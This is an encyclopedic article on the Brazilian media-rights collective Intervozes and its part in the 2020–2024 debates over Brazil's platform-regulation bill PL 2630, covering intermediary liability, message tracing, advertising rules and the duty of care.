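# Intervozes and Brazil's "Fake News Bill" (PL 2630), 2020 to 2024

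## Intervozes and the law on platforms before the bill

Intervozes – Coletivo Brasil de Comunicação Social is a Brazilian non-profit collective that campaigns for what it calls the human right to communication. Between 2020 and 2024 it tried to shape PL 2630 (Bill 2630 of 2020), which would have set new duties for social networks, search engines and messaging apps. Senator Alessandro Vieira was the bill's author. IDP (2023), a law school in Brasília, gives its official name as the "Brazilian Law of Freedom, Responsibility and Transparency on the Internet". The press called it the Fake News Bill and opponents called it the Censorship Bill. The Senate passed it in June 2020. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, put it on a fast track in April 2023 but dropped the planned vote a week later. In 2024 the Speaker of the Chamber announced a working group to draft a new text, and the Chamber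 never voted on PL 2630.

### A collective formed around broadcasting

Intervozes was founded in 2003, the first year of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's first government. Members interviewed for Vieira Junior's thesis, *Repertórios de ação coletiva e a efetividade das instituições participativas das comunicações* (2015), said that most of the founders had met in Enecos, the national organisation of communication students, and wanted to keep campaigning after they graduated. Vieira Junior was also a member, so the thesis had good access to the collective but little distance from it. Intervozes is legally a private, non-profit civil association. Full members join on the recommendation of existing ones and vote in a general assembly, and any change in campaigns goes through it. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network that Intervozes joined in 2017,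 describes it as based in São Paulo, with dozens of members in more than ten states. Part of its money comes from foundations. The Ford Foundation supported its manual on illegal practices in radio and television, Martins's *Caminhos para a luta pelo direito à comunicação no Brasil* (2015). Luminate, a philanthropic funder, lists commitments to Intervozes totalling US$400,000, including US$290,000 in 2023.

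For its first decade the collective's main opponents were broadcasters. Four networks (Globo, SBT, Record and Band) hold more than 71 per cent of Brazil's television audience, according to a 2017 study by Intervozes for Reporters Without Borders, cited in Silva's *Por uma outra comunicação?* (2022). The best-known of the collective's early cases began in 2005, when Intervozes and five other groups sued Rede TV!, a national network, over an afternoon show whose prank sketches, they argued, demeaned gay people and other minorities. The groups asked the court to revoke the network's licence. A judge suspended the show for 60 days, but Rede TV! ignored the order, and the telecommunications regulator sealed its antenna, which kept the network off the air for almost a day. Rede TV! then settled, paying a fine and financing 30 programmes on human rights, which the groups produced with public prosecutors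 under the title *Direitos de Resposta* ("Rights of Reply"). Intervozes' *This Interview was granted when we joined to APC* (2017) dates the lawsuit to 2006, but the programmes were on air by December 2005.

Intervozes set out the thinking behind such cases most fully in *Propostas centrais para a Conferência Nacional de Comunicação*, a list of 14 demands for a 2009 national conference on communication policy. It treated freedom of expression as only one part of the right to communicate. It held that people also need access to the means of producing and distributing information, and that the state must secure that access as well as refrain from censoring. To curb private concentration, Intervozes wanted Congress to implement the constitutional ban on media monopolies by limiting how many stations one group may own and barring ownership of different kinds of media at once. It distrusted governments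 nearly as much, and wanted civil society to hold a majority on the councils of public broadcasters and media users to hold half the seats on a new national regulator. It also wanted the law to set criteria for state advertising so that neither governments nor media companies could use it for political ends.

The last of the 14 demands, for a law of civil rights on the internet, bears directly on the later dispute over PL 2630. Intervozes asked for a right to communicate without surveillance and a right to browse without companies or governments storing a record of it, unless the user had agreed. It also wanted people who run blogs to be free to accept anonymous comments without being liable for what they say. This last request concerned intermediary liability, the legal responsibility of a platform for harm done by what other people post on it, but it dealt with blogs rather than platforms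 the size of Facebook.

In its 2017 interview on joining APC, Intervozes argued that the internet had not solved the old problem of concentration and was producing "new powerful intermediaries" that decide how information circulates. By the time it joined the debate on platforms, the collective had long argued for regulating private power. It had opposed surveillance and making one person liable for another's speech for just as long, and these positions sometimes conflict when applied to the clauses of a bill.

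### The Coalition, and who speaks for whom

Intervozes has mostly campaigned in alliances. A member told Vieira Junior that few organisations in Brazil put the right to communicate at the centre of their politics, so Intervozes needed partners to be heard. The alliance relevant here grew out of Marco Civil Já! ("Marco Civil Now!"), a campaign for Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil. Intervozes was one of the few groups in that campaign with a permanent representative in Brasília, and by its own account it linked the daily business of Congress with the organisations applying pressure from outside.

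Many of the same groups formed the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (Rights in Network Coalition; hereafter the Coalition) in July 2016, according to the consumer institute Idec, a founding member. The Coalition's founding text, *Rights in Network Coalition's Declaration*, commits it to universal access, net neutrality, freedom of expression, privacy and participatory governance of the internet. It had 38 member organisations in May 2020, 56 in July 2023 according to its guide (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2023), and 43 according to a later edition of the same guide (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2026). The members include consumer bodies, university laboratories, community radio and free-software groups, and describe their way of working as horizontal and collaborative.

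The Coalition issues open letters and technical notes in its own name. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Combater desinformação assegurando liberdade de expressão e privacidade* (2020), a note on the first version of PL 2630, is typical. It is written in the Coalition's voice throughout and ends with two contacts and a list of member organisations, including Intervozes.

One of the two contacts, under "Representation in Brasília", is Bia Barbosa, with an Intervozes e-mail address. Barbosa, a journalist, worked as an aide in the Chamber from 2010 to 2013 and took part in the campaigns for the Marco Civil and the data protection law of 2018. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists posts as executive coordinator of Intervozes from 2013 to 2019, as advocacy consultant to the Coalition in 2019 and 2020, and at Reporters Without Borders from 2021. She also became a director of DiraCom, another member of the Coalition.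 Barbosa was therefore representing the Coalition in Congress when PL 2630 reached the Senate, and had other employers by the time the Chamber took up the urgency vote in 2023, although she is often taken for the voice of Intervozes on platforms.

What a text shows about Intervozes' position therefore depends on who signed it. A document that Intervozes published as its own is evidence of its position. A Coalition note is evidence of a joint position, for which Intervozes shares responsibility as a member, but the list of names at the end does not show who drafted a sentence or who compromised on it. Intervozes is more closely tied to a Coalition text that it also signed separately, such as Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Plataforma em defesa dos direitos digitais* (2023), which lists both Intervozes and the Coalition as signatories. An individual's statement counts as Intervozes' view only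 if that person was speaking for it at the time. One mixed case is Intervozes' *Big Techs, Informação e Democracia na América Latina*, which summarizes a seminar it held with the Coalition in December 2023 and gives the points of consensus among some 70 participants from ten countries.

### Article 19 of the Marco Civil

PL 2630 would have been built on top of the Marco Civil, whose Article 19 fixed the general rule on intermediary liability. Suppose that a user uploads a video falsely accusing a shopkeeper of theft. The shopkeeper complains to the platform. The platform may take the video down under its own terms of use, but if it leaves the video up it owes the shopkeeper nothing. The shopkeeper then goes to court, and a judge finds the video defamatory and orders the platform to remove it. If the platform complies, it still owes nothing for the video. Only if it ignores the order does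 it become liable for the harm, alongside the person who made the accusation. (The Supreme Court narrowed Article 19 in 2025 but kept this rule for defamation.)

The order must clearly identify the material. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for questions of ordinary federal law, has read this as requiring the claimant to supply the exact web address (Monteiro 2024, *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?*). An exception covers intimate images published without consent, for which a notice from the victim is enough to trigger the platform's liability. Copyright also fell outside the rule, because rights holders had been blocking the Marco Civil bill in Congress and its supporters needed to get it moving. Under child protection law, a platform that ignores a notice about sexual abuse material faces criminal liability.

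Before 2014, Brazilian courts often held platforms liable once they had received a complaint, and in some cases even without one. Liability on notice encourages platforms to delete whatever anyone complains about, because a platform that leaves up a post after a complaint risks paying damages, while one that deletes a lawful post risks very little. Critics call the result private censorship. The first public draft of the Marco Civil nevertheless contained a notice-and-takedown rule. The court-order requirement replaced it only in the second round of an online consultation that the Ministry of Justice ran before sending the bill to Congress. In a 2025 APC interview, Flávia Lefèvre and Oona Castro of Instituto Nupef, a member of the Coalition, said the aim was for judges to assess whether a post is legal, free from the platforms' commercial interests.

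The main complaint about how things turned out, made in the same interview, is that platforms did little about disinformation and their recommendation systems often spread it further. Platforms earn money from the attention that harmful posts attract and from boosted content, which someone has paid to show to more people, while Article 19 shields them from claims for damages until a judge intervenes. Part of civil society concluded that platforms should have to act without waiting for a court. Lefèvre and Castro argue instead that Article 19 covers only what third parties post. In their view, recommending an illegal post or selling it a wider audience is the platform's own act, for which it is already liable under another article of the Marco Civil and consumer law. On this reading, the law needed to be enforced more than replaced. The argument depends largely on whether a court would treat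 a ranking algorithm as the company's own conduct or as part of hosting other people's speech, which Article 19 does not expressly address.

Intervozes' record from the years of the Marco Civil contains less on liability than on privacy. In 2012 it signed a joint letter, which Vieira Junior quotes, praising the whole bill as modern and balanced, but this was not an argument of its own for Article 19. It did object specifically to Article 15, which requires companies to keep records of users' activity for six months in case investigators want them. Intervozes regarded this as surveillance that treats every user as a suspect. The clause stayed in the law, and Intervozes raised the objection again in 2020 when senators proposed that messaging apps keep records of forwarded messages.

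### CGI.br and the 2018 election

Some of the ideas in the Marco Civil came from the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, which is neither a state agency nor a private organisation. It has overseen the governance of the Brazilian internet since 1995. It sets the rules for registering .br addresses, and the income from those registrations pays for its technical and research centres. On wider questions it issues guidelines and recommendations. According to the guide from Coalizão Direitos na Rede, government holds ten of its 21 seats, business four, civil society four and the scientific community three. The government used to appoint all the members, but since a reform in 2003 the other sectors have elected their own. The committee works slowly, by consensus. In 2009 it adopted ten principles for the internet, which the drafters of the Marco Civil worked from. One is that action against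 unlawful conduct should target those responsible for it, not the network that carried it. Lefèvre and Castro see Article 19 as applying that principle.

The committee is one of the few official bodies in which digital-rights groups have a vote, and they have defended it. When the government opened a consultation on restructuring CGI.br in 2017 without first asking the committee, the Coalition published a protest, which Intervozes cited in its own criticism submitted to the consultation. Barbosa won one of the civil-society seats in 2020. Councillors elected with the Coalition's support later coordinated CGI.br's working group on PL 2630, which gave the network a second way to take part in the debate. However, CGI.br's positions also reflect the agreement of companies and ministries, so they cannot be attributed to Intervozes or the Coalition alone.

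The 2018 presidential election made disinformation a matter for legislation. Shortly before the run-off, the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* reported that businesses were paying marketing agencies to send bulk WhatsApp messages against the Workers' Party, whose candidate, Fernando Haddad, lost to Jair Bolsonaro. Companies may not fund campaigns in Brazil, so the practice, if proved, would have been an illegal donation as well as a way to spread falsehoods. Bolsonaro denied any involvement, and in 2021 the Superior Electoral Court rejected the cases against his ticket for lack of proof. By then the report had changed the debate. In 2019 Congress opened an inquiry into fake news, and CGI.br held an international seminar on disinformation and democracy.

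The affair also exposed a gap in the law. Article 19 depends on a post having an address, so that a judge can order a company to take it down. A message that passes from phone to phone through encrypted groups has no address, and the company cannot read it. Removing one copy leaves the others in circulation, and the person who paid for the first thousand may never be identified. Legislators who wanted to reach that person began to look at automated accounts, paid distribution and the path a message takes, and all three became part of PL 2630.

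### How a bill moves through Congress

A Brazilian bill needs the approval of both houses. PL 2630 started in the Senate, so the Chamber acted as the reviewing house. If the Chamber had passed it with changes, the Senate would have decided on those changes before the bill went to the president to sign or veto.

In each house, a rapporteur writes the version that members vote on and decides, partly through negotiation, which proposals from parties, ministries, companies and campaigners go into it. The Chamber's rapporteur was Orlando Silva, of the Communist Party of Brazil. A bill normally passes through committees first, which can take years. Under the urgency procedure, deputies can vote to skip that stage and send the bill directly to the plenary. The Speaker, formally the president of the Chamber, sets the agenda after talks with party leaders and can still leave an urgent bill off it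 indefinitely.

A campaign could therefore persuade the rapporteur and still fail to get the bill passed. In an open letter of 20 April 2023, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023) thanked Silva for trying to mediate between the camps and conceded that the text could still improve. It nevertheless urged the deputies to approve urgency, because it saw further delay as a way to "bury the debate".

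## 2020 to 2022: liability, transparency and the tracing of messages

Senator Vieira introduced PL 2630 in May 2020, early in the pandemic, when senators were debating and voting remotely. By 25 June it had attracted at least 87 amendments, according to the *Nota técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 2630/2020* (2020), published that day by Data Privacy Brasil, a data protection research association. IDP puts the final number at 152. On 30 June, less than two months after the bill was introduced, the Senate passed it by 44 votes to 32. The text it sent to the Chamber had 36 articles, five more than the version Data Privacy Brasil had analysed.

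The Coalition had asked for a wider debate, arguing that a rushed process was bound to produce mistakes. But it also expected a vote within days, and on 29 May it sent senators a technical note with article-by-article amendments to the bill.

### The Coalition's note of May 2020

Intervozes published the note on its own website, although the positions in it are those of Coalizão Direitos na Rede as a whole.

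The main objection concerned liability. The bill as introduced did not mention the court-order rule in Article 19 of the Marco Civil, but the Coalition argued that it still changed the rule. Platforms would have had to ban "inauthentic accounts" or face penalties. The bill defined these partly as accounts created or used to spread disinformation, so a company would first have had to decide which posts were disinformation, without a judge's review and possibly without a complaint. The definition of disinformation covered misleading, manipulated or out-of-context content that might cause harm. A genuine photograph of a crowded hospital, posted with the wrong date, could arguably have qualified.

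The Coalition expected companies at risk of penalties to remove too much content and to leave most moderation to software. It also thought the bill would increase the power it was meant to limit, because private companies would decide what was true. It therefore wanted the law to regulate how accounts behave rather than what they post. Under its proposal, platforms would ban automated accounts that did not identify themselves as automated. They would pass complaints about disinformation to independent fact-checkers, under a code of conduct that CGI.br would coordinate.

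The Coalition kept the idea of disinformation but proposed a narrower definition. It covered content that was unequivocally false, forged and spread to deceive, and capable of causing harm, with exceptions for journalistic error, humour and parody. This would have protected the person with the misdated photograph, but it would have been hard to apply because somebody still had to judge intent. The Coalition assigned that judgment to at least two human fact-checkers, who had to be financially independent of both the platform and the publisher under review.

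Users would have gained a right to be heard before a platform acted. As soon as it opened a review, the platform would have to tell the user why, and whether the case came from a complaint or its own detection systems. The user would then have time to reply, correct the post or delete it. If the platform wrongly labelled a post as disinformation, it would have to publish a correction that reached at least the people who had seen the original. Once a case went to court, the platform could do only what the court ordered.

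The Coalition put most of its hopes in transparency. It asked for public reports every quarter, with figures on:

- users in Brazil;
- posts and accounts the platform had acted against, with separate totals for its own terms of use, the new law and court orders;
- automated accounts, artificial distribution networks and unlabelled advertising it had detected;
- the average time between detecting a problem and acting on it;
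- views, shares and reach of posts identified as disinformation.

The reports would also describe the moderation rules in force, including the algorithms used, and the staff who applied them. Platforms and messaging apps would have to give academic researchers access to detailed data, including the false content. Every advertisement and boosted post would carry a label and the name of whoever had paid for it. For posts about candidates or parties, the public would also see roughly how much the advertiser had spent, how long the post ran and what kind of audience it targeted.

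The Senate's final text followed several of these proposals. It defined boosted content in nearly the same terms, required quarterly reports and banned outside tools for sending messages in bulk. It no longer defined disinformation, and an "inauthentic account" now meant only one that impersonated someone else to deceive the public. These changes removed much of the liability problem that the Coalition had raised in May. However, senators had also added a duty that nobody had yet proposed at the time of the 29 May note.

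### How Article 10 would have traced a message

*Comunicações privadas, investigações e direitos* (Rodrigues, Santarém and Vieira, 2022) dates the tracing clause to 2 June 2020, when Senator Alessandro Vieira proposed a rewrite of his own bill. His written justification did not mention the clause, which required any app with a forwarding function to keep records of the whole chain of forwards, back to the origin, for at least a year. The Senate's rapporteur, Ângelo Coronel, narrowed the clause to "mass forwarding", and this version became Article 10.

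The article would have applied to messaging services with at least two million registered users, such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It had five elements:

1. Only messages sent to groups, broadcast lists or similar tools for reaching many people counted. A forward from one person to another did not.
2. Mass forwarding meant that more than five users had sent the same message in this way within a period of up to 15 days.
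3. If the message reached fewer than 1,000 users in total, the app had to destroy its records.
4. If it reached 1,000 or more, the app had to keep a record for three months of which users had mass-forwarded it, when they did so and how many people received it. The app did not have to keep the message itself.
5. Investigators could obtain the record only with a court order, as evidence in a criminal case about the mass forwarding of illegal content.

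*Rastreabilidade, metadados e direitos fundamentais* (Aguiar, Bioni and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example from *Folha de S.Paulo* in which a journalist called Larissa sends a message to three groups of 250 people. Three colleagues forward it to a group of fact-checkers, and two of the fact-checkers send it back to the journalists. The message then has six senders, one more than the bill's article on tracing allowed before it treated a message as mass-forwarded.

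Suppose that the fact-checkers' group has 300 members, and that Larissa sends the message on day 1, her colleagues forward it on day 10 and the fact-checkers return it on day 14. On day 1 the message has one sender and 750 recipients, so it meets neither threshold. On day 10 it has about 1,050 recipients but only four senders, which is still too few. It qualifies only on day 14, and the app must then produce a record that includes what Larissa did on day 1, which is possible only if the app logged her message at the time. Since nothing on day 1 set her message apart from millions of others, the app would have had to log every group message. To avoid counting the same person twice, it would also have needed to keep the recipients' phone numbers for those two weeks, although the final record contained only a total.

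ITS Rio, a technology-policy institute that belongs to the Coalition, also found the 15-day limit unclear. If the period began when someone first sent a message, a message that crossed the thresholds on day 16 would fall outside the rule. If the period was a moving window, the app might already have deleted the earliest records, including the origin investigators were looking for.

### The dispute over tracing

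When Coronel presented his text, the Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede) said in a statement quoted by the news site Brasil de Fato that fighting disinformation could not justify private companies holding "gigantic" databases of personal data. It set out its full case on 1 September 2020 in *PL 2630*, a set of amendments for the Chamber, which asked deputies to delete Article 10. The Coalition argued that the article reversed the presumption of innocence because apps would store data on people who were not suspected of anything. It said that journalists, researchers and ordinary users who forwarded a false message to denounce it would appear in the same record as those who had spread it deliberately, and would have to explain themselves. In *Folha*'s example, all six people in the record are journalists or fact-checkers.

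The Coalition objected for similar reasons to another article, which allowed platforms to demand identity documents from users on the basis of a complaint alone. It argued that people running disinformation campaigns could forge documents, while honest users would give more data to companies that already held too much.

The most technical dispute was over encryption. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipients' devices can read a message. To apply Article 10, an app would have to recognise that two encrypted messages were the same without reading either. One way is to attach a hash, a short code calculated from the content, so that identical messages carry identical codes. The text would stay encrypted, but ITS Rio pointed out that anyone with a copy of a message and access to the database could calculate its code and find everyone who had sent it, whether or not the message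 was illegal.

The system would also have been easy to evade. Changing a comma produces a different hash, and copying and pasting a message starts a new chain. A firm that sells bulk messaging could automate both, or use foreign numbers. Aguiar and colleagues concluded that professionals would escape tracing, while people who forwarded messages out of political conviction would stay on record. Even an unbroken chain might only lead to someone who had copied the text from another platform.

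Câmara dos Deputados' *Relatório do Grupo de Trabalho Aperfeiçoamento da Legislação Brasileira* summarises the case that supporters of tracing made at the Chamber's hearings in 2021. Pablo Ortellado, a professor at the University of São Paulo, argued that people use messaging apps for mass communication as well as private conversation, and that hidden chains of forwards encourage crime because investigators have no technical means of finding the source. He said Article 10 would not break encryption, because the company's server already stores forwarded material and could record the forwarding without decrypting anything. Ivar Hartmann, of the business school Insper, stressed the safeguards, saying that the article covered a tiny share of messages and that only a court could open the records. João Brant, of the Instituto Cultura e Democracia, thought it a mistake to give messages aimed at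 a large public the same privacy as personal ones.

Hartmann was right about the records an app would keep for three months, but critics objected mainly to what it would have to collect in the 15 days before. Ortellado's argument is strongest for photographs, audio and video. Rodrigues and colleagues discuss a version of it in which WhatsApp would log each user who requests a media file already on its servers. They reply that Article 10 covered any "message", including text, and did not mention files. A clause limited to media files might have answered part of the encryption objection, but not the one about people who forward something to denounce it.

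As a member of the Coalition, Intervozes took part in the demand to delete Article 10. Its own September 2020 paper does not discuss tracing, and the closest it came to commenting separately was a column that one of its members wrote a year later.

### How the Chamber dropped the mandate

The Chamber took much longer over the bill than the Senate had. In 2020 it held eleven panels with 72 specialists, and the panel on messaging largely agreed that storing metadata was dangerous for privacy and would not identify who had created disinformation. In June 2021 the Speaker, Arthur Lira, set up a working group, with Orlando Silva as rapporteur, which held 15 public hearings. Ramênia Vieira spoke for Intervozes at the second, on 10 August. According to the Chamber's summary, she asked for more transparency and accountability. She wanted users to know the platforms' moderation policies, and she wanted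 platforms to disclose how they select content and when their algorithms affect what users can express.

By then several alternatives to Article 10 were in circulation, and Aguiar and colleagues compared them. They judged Brant's proposal, which still had apps store message chains for three months, as intrusive as the original. Under a proposal by Flávia Lefèvre and Diego Canabarro, apps would store nothing in advance, but police or prosecutors could ask them to start preserving the records of particular suspects. Aguiar and colleagues preferred a stricter version, which a commission of jurists had proposed, in which a court had to approve the request first. Its drawback is that investigators can follow a suspect from the day of the order but cannot go back to find who started a message that has already spread.

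Silva's draft, which the working group discussed on 4 November 2021, took a similar approach. Jonas Valente, a member of Intervozes and a researcher at the University of Brasília, wrote in a column for the website Congresso em Foco that the draft no longer required apps to trace chains of messages. It also left out a duty to identify the original sender, which had appeared in one version circulating among deputies. It restricted forwarding to multiple recipients, to slow the spread of messages, and gave investigators access to suspects' metadata by court order. Valente called this a substantial advance because it could reduce the circulation of illegal content without violating data protection.

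The draft let platforms write their own codes of conduct, which CGI.br would only certify. According to Valente, this was one of the points Intervozes and the Coalition still wanted changed. Valente also criticised the draft's new crime of coordinated mass distribution of falsehoods as a risk to freedom of expression.

On 7 December 2021, the working group presented its report, which left out the tracing mandate. But as Rodrigues and colleagues pointed out, the Senate could still have restored its own text if the Chamber had passed the new one.

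### Intervozes on advertising and payment for news

In August 2020 a coalition of business associations, including the main bodies of broadcasters, newspapers and advertising agencies, asked the Chamber to add rules on digital advertising and payment for journalism to the bill. After meeting with the coalition and talking with internet companies, Intervozes replied in September with *Contribuições ao debate sobre regulação de publicidade e remuneração por direitos autorais*, the most detailed statement it issued on its own in these years.

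The associations wanted platforms to be liable for harm caused by any content that someone had paid to boost. They said this would correct an unfair advantage, since platforms competed with them for advertising under lighter rules. Intervozes answered that Brazilian law did not make newspapers or broadcasters directly liable for abusive advertisements either. The courts mostly held the advertiser responsible, even when a product appeared inside a programme. Intervozes wanted the same rule for all media, because a special rule for platforms would create the imbalance that the associations complained of.

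Intervozes did accept one difference, that a platform may sell wider reach to someone it has never identified, whereas a newspaper normally knows who bought an advertisement. It proposed that platforms be required to identify their advertisers and share liability with them if they failed to do so, so that an injured person could claim from the platform. The Coalition had made almost the same proposal two weeks earlier. For groups that had warned in May against introducing liability indirectly, this was a real concession, though it covered only paid content, and only cases where the victim would otherwise have nobody to sue. It would not have satisfied the advertising industry. At a hearing in 2021, Alexandre Gibotti argued that platforms should as a rule share responsibility for everything they boost.

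Intervozes also opposed forcing platforms to join Conar, the advertising industry's self-regulation council. Membership was voluntary for everyone else, and Intervozes thought some of Conar's rules protected consumers less than international standards did. Conar could take weeks to recommend withdrawing an advertisement, by which time a short online campaign might be over. Intervozes preferred public regulation, or co-regulation along the lines of PL 2630, because it could impose fines and would bind every company.

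Intervozes's older quarrel with the broadcasters is clearest in its objection to applying existing advertising laws to the internet. Those laws protect the practice of media outlets paying agencies a bonus, usually 20 per cent of the advertisement's price. Small outlets can seldom afford this, and in 2006 the federal audit court found that it concentrated advertising in a few hands. Intervozes supported the associations' proposal that advertisements aimed at Brazilians be sold through a representative in Brazil, partly so that the sales would be taxed there, but it wanted the rule to cover all advertising.

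Intervozes accepted that payment for journalism was an important subject but opposed adding it to the bill at the last moment. The European Union had debated its copyright directive for more than two years and produced 32 articles, whereas the associations wanted to settle the matter in a single clause. Nobody had decided who would collect and distribute the money. The clause might also have increased media concentration, because large publishers were best placed to negotiate with platforms. The journalists' professional body had not publicly asked for it. Intervozes wanted a separate debate on copyright that would also include schools, libraries and artists.

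It lost that argument in the working group, whose December 2021 text required platforms to pay for the journalistic content they used. Valente repeated the objection in the November 2021 column and again asked for a separate law.

### The urgency vote of April 2022

Supporters of the working group's report needed the urgency procedure to bring it to the plenary. On 6 April 2022 the Chamber voted 249 to 207 in favour of urgency, but the request failed because it needed 257 votes, an absolute majority of the 513 deputies. Brazil held its general election that October without the law.

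## Early 2023: duty of care and the dispute over a regulator

Lula won the October election and took office on 1 January 2023. A week later, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, hoping to provoke a military coup. Researchers had already found that platforms were taking money to spread such appeals. *Especial Regulação* (2023), a collection of articles from Desinformante, a news site about disinformation, reports that in August 2022 Facebook accepted all the advertisements that the campaign group Global Witness submitted, although they broke its rules. NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found material in Facebook's advertising library from pages that called for a coup after Lula's victory.

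In late March a pupil killed a teacher at a school in São Paulo, and on 5 April a man killed four children at a nursery in Blumenau. At a meeting in April the justice minister, Flávio Dino, told the platforms to take down incitement to school violence immediately, according to *PL das Fake News*, a page on the bill by the news site Congresso em Foco. His ministry also issued an ordinance against "flagrantly illegal" content on social networks. Bia Kicis, a deputy from Bolsonaro's party, proposed suspending the ordinance, according to a list of bills from the Senado Federal. The government was acting without a specific law, which strengthened the case for passing one.

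At the end of March the federal government sent Orlando Silva a proposal built on a "duty of care", a term from civil law for the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent one's activity from harming others. Platforms would have had to act diligently and in good time against content that constituted or incited crimes in seven areas, including attacks on democracy, terrorism and crimes against children. The government also wanted to ban paid promotion of posts that incited hatred or denied historical facts.

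Coalizão Direitos na Rede set out its objections to such a duty on 12 April and repeated them in July in *Contribuições para a Consulta do CGI.br sobre Regulação de Plataformas Digitais* (2023), its reply to a public consultation. It argued that judges should decide whether a post is a crime, and that "incitement" was too open to interpretation for companies to apply. It preferred obligations to assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning the risk of harm from how a service works at scale, because these did not depend on a list of forbidden subjects.

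### The open letter and the urgency vote

The Coalition still wanted the bill passed. Intervozes, a member of the network, also signed Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta Aberta* (2023), the open letter of 20 April, in its own name. The Coalition had complained of haste in 2020, but the signatories now asked deputies to approve urgency, citing 27 technical meetings in the Chamber and more than 150 specialists heard. They argued that 8 January had shown how little the platforms did to contain attacks on democracy.

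Their support was conditional on public regulation with checks and balances and the participation of several sectors. They also repeated the Coalition's 2020 warnings about surveillance and about giving companies more power over speech. The letter does not mention a duty of care, liability for boosted posts or a particular regulator, so Intervozes' signature does not show what it thought of those clauses.

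On 25 April the Chamber approved urgency for the bill by 238 votes to 192. That was eleven votes fewer than the failed request of 2022, but this time a simple majority was enough.

### The draft of 27 April

Two days later, Orlando Silva presented a text of 60 articles in *Parecer proferido em Plenário ao Projeto de Lei nº 2.630, de 2020* (2023). Article 2 applied it to social networks, search engines and messaging apps with an average of more than 10 million monthly users in Brazil. It excluded online shops, non-profit encyclopaedias, scientific repositories and several other services. Coutinho and Kira, in *PL das Fake News na regulação da internet* (2023), criticised the reliance on a purely numerical test. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2020) had earlier proposed a threshold proportional to Brazil's population so that the law would not become outdated quickly.

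Articles 7 to 10 dealt with systemic risk. Each company would have to assess the risks created by its design and algorithms every year, and again before launching a feature that might seriously affect those risks. The assessment would have to cover illegal content, freedom of expression and media pluralism, public health, elections, discrimination and harm to groups such as women and children. The company would then have to take reasonable and proportionate measures in response, such as changing its recommendation system.

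The duty of care came in Article 11. Companies had to work diligently to prevent and reduce the spread of third-party content that might constitute:

- crimes against the democratic rule of law;
- terrorism or preparation for it;
- inducing or assisting suicide or self-harm;
- crimes against children and adolescents, including incitement to them;
- racism;
- violence against women, including political violence;
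- obstruction of health measures during a declared public health emergency.

An assessor had to consider a company's efforts as a whole and could not find a breach from isolated cases. Silva had dropped the government's general reference to incitement but kept it for crimes against children.

Articles 12 to 15 created a "security protocol" for emergencies. An authority, which the draft did not name, could open one for up to 30 days if a risk listed in Article 7 was imminent or a company's response was negligent or inadequate. The decision had to give evidence of the danger, identify the companies and define the subjects it covered. The authority could extend the protocol if milder measures had failed, and then had to review it every 30 days.

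Under Article 6, a company could be jointly liable with the author of a post for harm from content that someone had paid the platform to distribute. It could also be jointly liable for harm from third-party content if it breached its duty of care during a security protocol. Article 55 made both cases exceptions to Article 19 of the Marco Civil. Outside a protocol, a breach of the duty could lead to administrative penalties but not to damages under Article 6.

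Companies would also have to publish transparency reports every six months (Article 23), pay for an independent audit every year (Article 24) and give research institutions free access to detailed data (Article 25), subject to trade secrets and data protection. The penalties in Article 47 ranged from a warning to temporary suspension of the service. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the group's Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per infraction.

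The timetable was flawed because the duty of care would take effect on publication, while the risk and transparency reports meant to show whether companies were meeting it would become compulsory only 12 months later.

### One message under two laws

Suppose a user posts a call to attack a named private school. Parents keep their children at home, and the school sues the platform to recover its losses.

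| How the message circulates | Article 19 of the Marco Civil | Draft of 27 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary post | The platform owes damages only if it disobeys a court order to remove the post. | The same rule applies. The platform's general handling of such threats counts towards its duty of care, but this post alone cannot prove a breach. |
| As a boosted post | The same rule applies on the usual reading, though some lawyers argue that the platform is already liable for what it promotes. | The platform can be jointly liable with the author from the start, without a court order or a complaint. |
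| As one of thousands of copies, during a protocol on threats to schools | The school needs a court order that identifies each copy. | The platform can be liable for a copy once a user has reported it, but only while the protocol lasts. |

The emergency rule temporarily restored, for a limited subject, a form of liability that the Marco Civil's drafters had abandoned, under which a company could be held liable for a post after being notified of it. Under Article 16, a user's report was enough to prove that the company knew about a post. According to Silva's explanation of the draft, the company must also have failed to take the measures the law required. But those measures were to be assessed as a whole under Article 11, while a claim for damages would concern a single post. The text did not make clear whether a platform that removed 9,900 of 10,000 reported threats would owe damages for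 the other 100.

### Over-removal and the limits the Coalition wanted

A company in that position has a strong reason to delete anything doubtful. Bruna Santos, a researcher in Berlin and a member of the Coalition, told Desinformante that platforms might respond to a duty of care with filters that also removed borderline posts, and that nobody would know whether they had until the law was in force. Ricardo Campos, who teaches at Goethe University Frankfurt, was less worried, arguing that platforms already moderate without any transparency and that legal criteria would shed light on a "black box". That would address the secrecy, but a company can be fully open about its rules and still remove too much.

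The draft offered some protection. Article 18 required platforms to tell users why they had acted against a post, whether software alone had made the decision, and how to appeal. Article 15 set penalties for companies that abused their powers during a protocol. FNDC's *Regulação das plataformas digitais é necessária e urgente* (2023), a statement by a national forum that campaigns for more democratic media, relied on the notice and appeal rules to argue that the bill would end private censorship. FNDC overstated the bill's limits when it added that platforms could act only against grave and imminent risks, since the draft let them enforce their own terms of use.

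Coalizão Direitos na Rede responded by proposing to limit the duty of care to emergencies. In texts of 28 April and 1 May, which the July reply restates, it described this as a possible compromise between different opinions. Platforms would assess risks continuously but would have to act on content only when there was a grave and imminent danger to people's physical safety, public health or democracy. The Coalition gave incitement to attack schools as an example. The procedure could last no more than 30 days, a firmer limit than Silva's, and could not lead to general monitoring or weaker encryption.

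This was hard to reconcile with the same reply's demand that the law leave the Marco Civil's liability rules unchanged, because Silva's protocol created an exception to them. The Coalition had accepted in practice that a court order could not always come first, but had not revised the principle to match.

Intervozes itself made a similar point in early May. Viviane Tavares, of its executive coordination, told Desinformante that somebody still had to establish which content the platforms could moderate on their own under the duty of care, and which they could remove only by court order under Article 19. She said that critics of the companies' inaction could not "run the risk of giving them superpowers". She saw this as a reason for a regulator independent of both government and business.

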